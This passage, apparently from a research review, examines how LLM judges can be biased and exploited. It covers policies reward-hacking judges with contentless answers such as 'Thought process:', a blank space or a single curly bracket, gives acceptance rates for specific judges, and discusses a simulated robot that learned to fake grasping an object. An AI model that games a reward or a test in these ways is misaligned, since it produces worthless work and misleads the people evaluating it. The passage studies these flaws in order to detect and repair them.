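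| Formatting | Step-by-step reasoning reduced it by a fifth to a quarter in two judges | Newer Skywork data more than halved it | Mixed |
| Self-preference | The reminder lowered it from 7.6% to 5.2% in GPT-3.5 and did nothing in GPT-4 | Mixed panels reduced it on code | Unclear |

The heuristic explanation works best when the cue is a sentence added to the prompt, and worst for order and length, which are present in every comparison.

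Even when a debiasing method made for people also works on a judge, that is weak evidence about the cause of the judge's error, because chat models are trained to follow instructions, including warnings. Sumita and colleagues suggest that their reminder worked by making the models aware of their biases and more careful. But the models might equally have inferred from it which sentence the experimenters wanted them to ignore. The same doubt applies to telling a model to act as a rational investor. Bini and colleagues found that models given this instruction more often described their own reasoning as analytical, but a model playing that role would do so whether or not its reasoning had changed.

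A better test would include cases where the suspicious cue favors the better answer. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. Claiming that a majority prefers an answer adds 1.5 to that answer's log-odds. A warning could make the judge compare the answers more carefully, raising its log-odds for the better answer from 1 to 2 before the claim is counted. Or it could make the judge subtract 1 from the log-odds of any answer that a majority supports.

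| | Accuracy when the majority is wrong | Accuracy when the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 38% | 92% |
| The warning leads to a more careful comparison | 62% | 97% |
| The warning leads the judge to mark down the majority's choice | 62% | 82% |

The two effects produce different results only when the majority is right, so Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which the majority was always wrong, can't distinguish them.

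Yang and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their detector, though not on warnings. A version trained on labels alone, without written analyses, did well on the ordinary test. But it misclassified most cases in a set where the majority was always right, and its accuracy fell to zero in a set where the longer answer was always right, because it had learned to object to the cue itself. The version trained on written analyses stayed accurate on both sets.

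## What does the human comparison hide when a judge is used as a reward?

In nearly all the tests so far, a researcher picked a cue, such as a claim about a majority, and measured how far it moved a judge's verdicts. A judge that passes such a test may still make a poor reward. If the model being trained, called the policy, happens to exploit a flaw in the judge, training reinforces that behavior, whether or not anyone has named the flaw. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

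An audit averages a judge's errors over the edits that someone thought to test, whereas training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge scores highest. Suppose a judge ignores 99 of 100 irrelevant features but wrongly accepts 90% of the answers that have the hundredth. Its average error across the features is under one percentage point, which looks excellent, but a policy trained against this judge could still learn to put the hundredth feature in every answer.

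A list of biases taken from psychology covers errors people make when judging things that people plausibly say and write. People rarely answer an exam question with only a colon, so psychologists have had no reason to study whether examiners would accept that answer. A policy can easily produce it, and if the judge accepts it, training will make it more common.

### Answers with no content

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding this flaw when a training run failed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the policy, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge saw the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, the finished policy wrote only "Thought process:" 94%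 of the time. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses as correct.

The researchers then tried ten responses without content on a range of judges and five sets of questions. They included a blank space, single punctuation marks and phrases that usually introduce a solution. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o accepted a blank space 35.9% of the time, a colon 24.4% of the time, and a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step 53.6% of the time. (The paper's text gives 35% as the upper figure for punctuation, but in its results table that figure belongs to the blank space.)

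The table compares these errors with how closely the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The last three judges had special training, described below as part of the remedy.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Contentless answers accepted, average | Highest rate for any answer and question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
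| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.87 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted answers with no content more than four times as often. Checking it against human verdicts on ordinary answers would not have revealed this weakness.

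### Why training favours emptiness

Suppose a policy can solve 20% of its training problems, and the judge never passes its wrong solutions. Trying to solve every problem then earns an average reward of 0.20. If the judge accepts an empty answer 35% of the time, leaving every answer empty earns 0.35. Training therefore favours empty answers, even though they reduce the policy's accuracy from 20% to zero.

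A policy that could solve half the problems would earn less by leaving every answer empty, but it might still gain by leaving only the hard ones empty. The weaker policy could also gain this way, earning 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35, or 0.48, if it could tell which problems it couldn't solve.

No familiar bias in human graders predicts this. A preference for long, confident or well-formatted answers can only raise a score when there is an answer to grade. If anything, an auditor who knew about length bias would expect empty answers to be safe from inflated scores, because they are so short.

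### Why would a judge accept nothing?

Larger judges aren't reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest, 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest contentless answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were barely better than chance. The rate of accepting contentless answers rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

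Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smallest model compares surface wording and so rejects any answer worded differently from the correct one. Slightly larger models may accept a loose resemblance, while mid-sized models compare more carefully. The largest may solve the question themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. Those two would often match, so the judge would accept the policy's answer whatever it was.

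Removing the question from the prompt tests this idea, because a judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. Llama 3 8B also accepted contentless answers to 82% of competition problems, though it could probably solve very few of them. Solving the question therefore can't be the whole explanation.

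Qwen2.5-72B agrees closely with people, which shows that it doesn't usually ignore the response. If it always did, it would also pass ordinary wrong solutions. Perhaps it falls back on its own solution only when the response contains no final answer to compare. Zhao and colleagues don't determine the mechanism.

Extra deliberation had mixed effects on the judges, although it ought to help a hasty person. Having them reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

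### Text that looks like thinking

Several of the accepted answers are phrases that usually introduce reasoning. Similar phrases can also sway a judge that compares two answers. Wang and colleagues noticed in their study of reasoning models that DeepSeek judges tended to favour the later answer. On the Emerton preference set, DeepSeek-V3 was right 93% of the time when the better answer came last, but only 39% when it came first. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers pushed verdicts further towards the later one.

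They call this superficial reflection bias. They hypothesize that the models learned from examples in which long reasoning leads to a final answer. A judge with that habit might treat the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a dedicated reasoning model, so they suggest that it shares training data with DeepSeek's reasoning models.

Later measurements make reasoning data a less likely main source. Zhou and colleagues put the better answer first, inserted the same phrase, and measured how often correct verdicts became wrong. The rate was 11.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.5% for o4-mini, both reasoning models, compared with 13.5% for GPT-3.5, which predates reasoning models, and 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of these changes happened by chance, but the figures don't show that reasoning models are especially susceptible.

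The judge could have learned the pattern from ordinary text alone, since people who write "wait" often go on to correct themselves. The pattern would then reflect a convention of human writing, not necessarily a bias in how people judge. A policy can't insert text between two answers in a judge's prompt, but it could fill its own answer with second thoughts. Neither study tested whether training would encourage this.

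### Teaching judges to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues treated the flaw as a gap in the judge's training data. They began with 160,000 judged responses that other researchers had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled that sentence incorrect, since it typically restates what the problem asks for without solving any of it. They trained two new judges, the Master-RMs, on the combined data.

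The new judges accepted contentless answers less than 1% of the time on average, even though none of the ten test answers appeared in the added data. Most of the improvement may have come from the original data rather than the 20,000 additions. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same Qwen2.5-7B model and learned only from the original data, had an average error rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The additions mainly lowered the highest error rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%. That reduction still matters when the judge is used as a reward, because a policy can learn to repeat the one answer that the judge wrongly accepts most often.

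Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against the repaired judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a similar repair that was tested this way. Researchers retrained a judge on tokens that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, this cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers from 655 to 42, and it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search still found tokens that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. At 31%, the policy in the worked example would still get more reward from an empty trick than from solving 20% of its problems, if it discovered the trick.

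### What lists of human biases did find

Lists of human biases have also pointed to real exploits. Policies have learned to exploit judges' preferences for length and flattery, whatever the origin of those preferences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier training runs that ended in padding, self-praise or a flattering tone. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they recreated such failures by giving a judge a known bias toward particular words, blessings, self-praise or a certain format. The judge added a bonus for these features, and the researchers separately tracked the score without it.

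The policies exploited the bias in six of eight combinations of bias and task, after 68 to 478 training steps. Their score, excluding the bonus, then fell or stopped rising. Training on an unbiased reward raised the policy's score on a set of medical questions from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The researchers added the biases themselves, so the experiment shows what a policy does with such a bias but not how many judges have one. Policies tended to exploit a feature sooner if it often accompanied good answers early in training. Many cues that sway people, such as detail and confidence, do often accompany better answers. Lists of biases that people have named may therefore be quite useful for anticipating early exploits, although six runs are weak evidence for this.

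Models can learn to fool human raters too. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot on human ratings of short videos. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people with limited time to check them. In both cases, the exploit had to look like success to a person, unlike "Thought process:", which nobody would mistake for a solution.

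Other exploits are closer to human weaknesses but depend on the particular judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score. The new prompt wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of the technical terms the judge weighted most heavily. An auditor might have anticipated that the judge would favour jargon, but couldn't have learned from the list of biases which terms it would favour.

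### Do judges that pass audits resist training?

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be exploited when it is used as a reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to check mathematics answers. Among answers that a simple program had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before this training, and it was also right more often when it accepted an answer. But when it was used to train a policy, its rewards surged after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o rated the policy's answers as getting worse. The policy had learned to write single symbols or gibberish. The original, less accurate model wasn't exploited in this way when used as a reward, although it also accepted many nonsense answers in a separate test.

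Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) explain in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* why a test of the judge alone can mislead. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates:

exposure = share of answers with the pattern × share of those answers that the judge accepts

The training method scored 256 answers at each step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time would be rewarded about 6.1 times per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time would be rewarded about 0.7 times per step, so it would be less urgent to fix even though it fools the judge more reliably.

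To test this, Lyu and colleagues taught small policies 14 known patterns at different rates and trained them against seven judges. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern they exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Two of the judges were the ones Huang and colleagues had compared. Policies exploited the more accurate one in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the other in one.

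Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. For each problem, the method compares eight answers and measures how far each reward is above or below the group's average, relative to the spread of rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is about 2.47 if the judge accepts one answer in eight and 0.54 if it accepts six in eight. A successful trick therefore changes the policy much more when honest attempts fail than when they also succeed.

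Repairing the flaw with the highest acceptance rate may achieve little. Lyu and colleagues blocked that pattern in two further runs, and the policy still exploited the one it had exploited before. In two other runs they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy exploited another.

These runs needed deliberate preparation. Without it, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the starting policy contained any of the 14 patterns, and the unprepared policies didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. The exposure calculation also covers only the patterns someone has listed. Still, the policies in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues learned exploits without being taught them.

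Newer judges can be much more robust and still have one serious gap. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted each of their test strings on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B, released the same year, accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but a single curly bracket on 84.7%. An audit that omitted the bracket would have found few errors.

Some judges have done well in both kinds of test. xVerify, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, almost never accepted nonsense answers. When Huang and colleagues used a version of it as a reward, its scores stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training, and none of Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited a smaller version. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. But Zhao and colleagues' judges also answered only yes or no in the main test, and several accepted most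 answers with no content. xVerify's training in checking answers may matter more than its lack of written reasoning.

Some evidence beyond mathematics is also encouraging. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges that scored medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Before training, the stronger judge agreed with a panel of reference models 92% of the time, and the weaker one 76% to 82% of the time. The stronger judge's rewards stayed close to the panel's during training. For the weaker judge, Gupta and Joshi report that the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. Even with the stronger judge, models that compared answers without the criteria preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so a more accurate judge couldn't make up for what the criteria left out.

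There is less evidence on judges trained to resist human-named biases. In one judge that Zhou and colleagues trained this way, their twelve kinds of cue overturned 10.8% of correct verdicts, down from 26.9% before the training. They tested the trained judge on benchmarks but didn't train a policy against it, and their cues didn't include a contentless answer. Gupta and Joshi also mention a reward model that resisted deliberate attacks but still failed once a policy trained against it.

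They recommend measuring a judge's errors on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training. But occasional checks may not be enough to correct the policy. In one experiment they review, researchers alternated a flawed judge with a fully reliable one. The researchers had to use the reliable judge every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the exploit.
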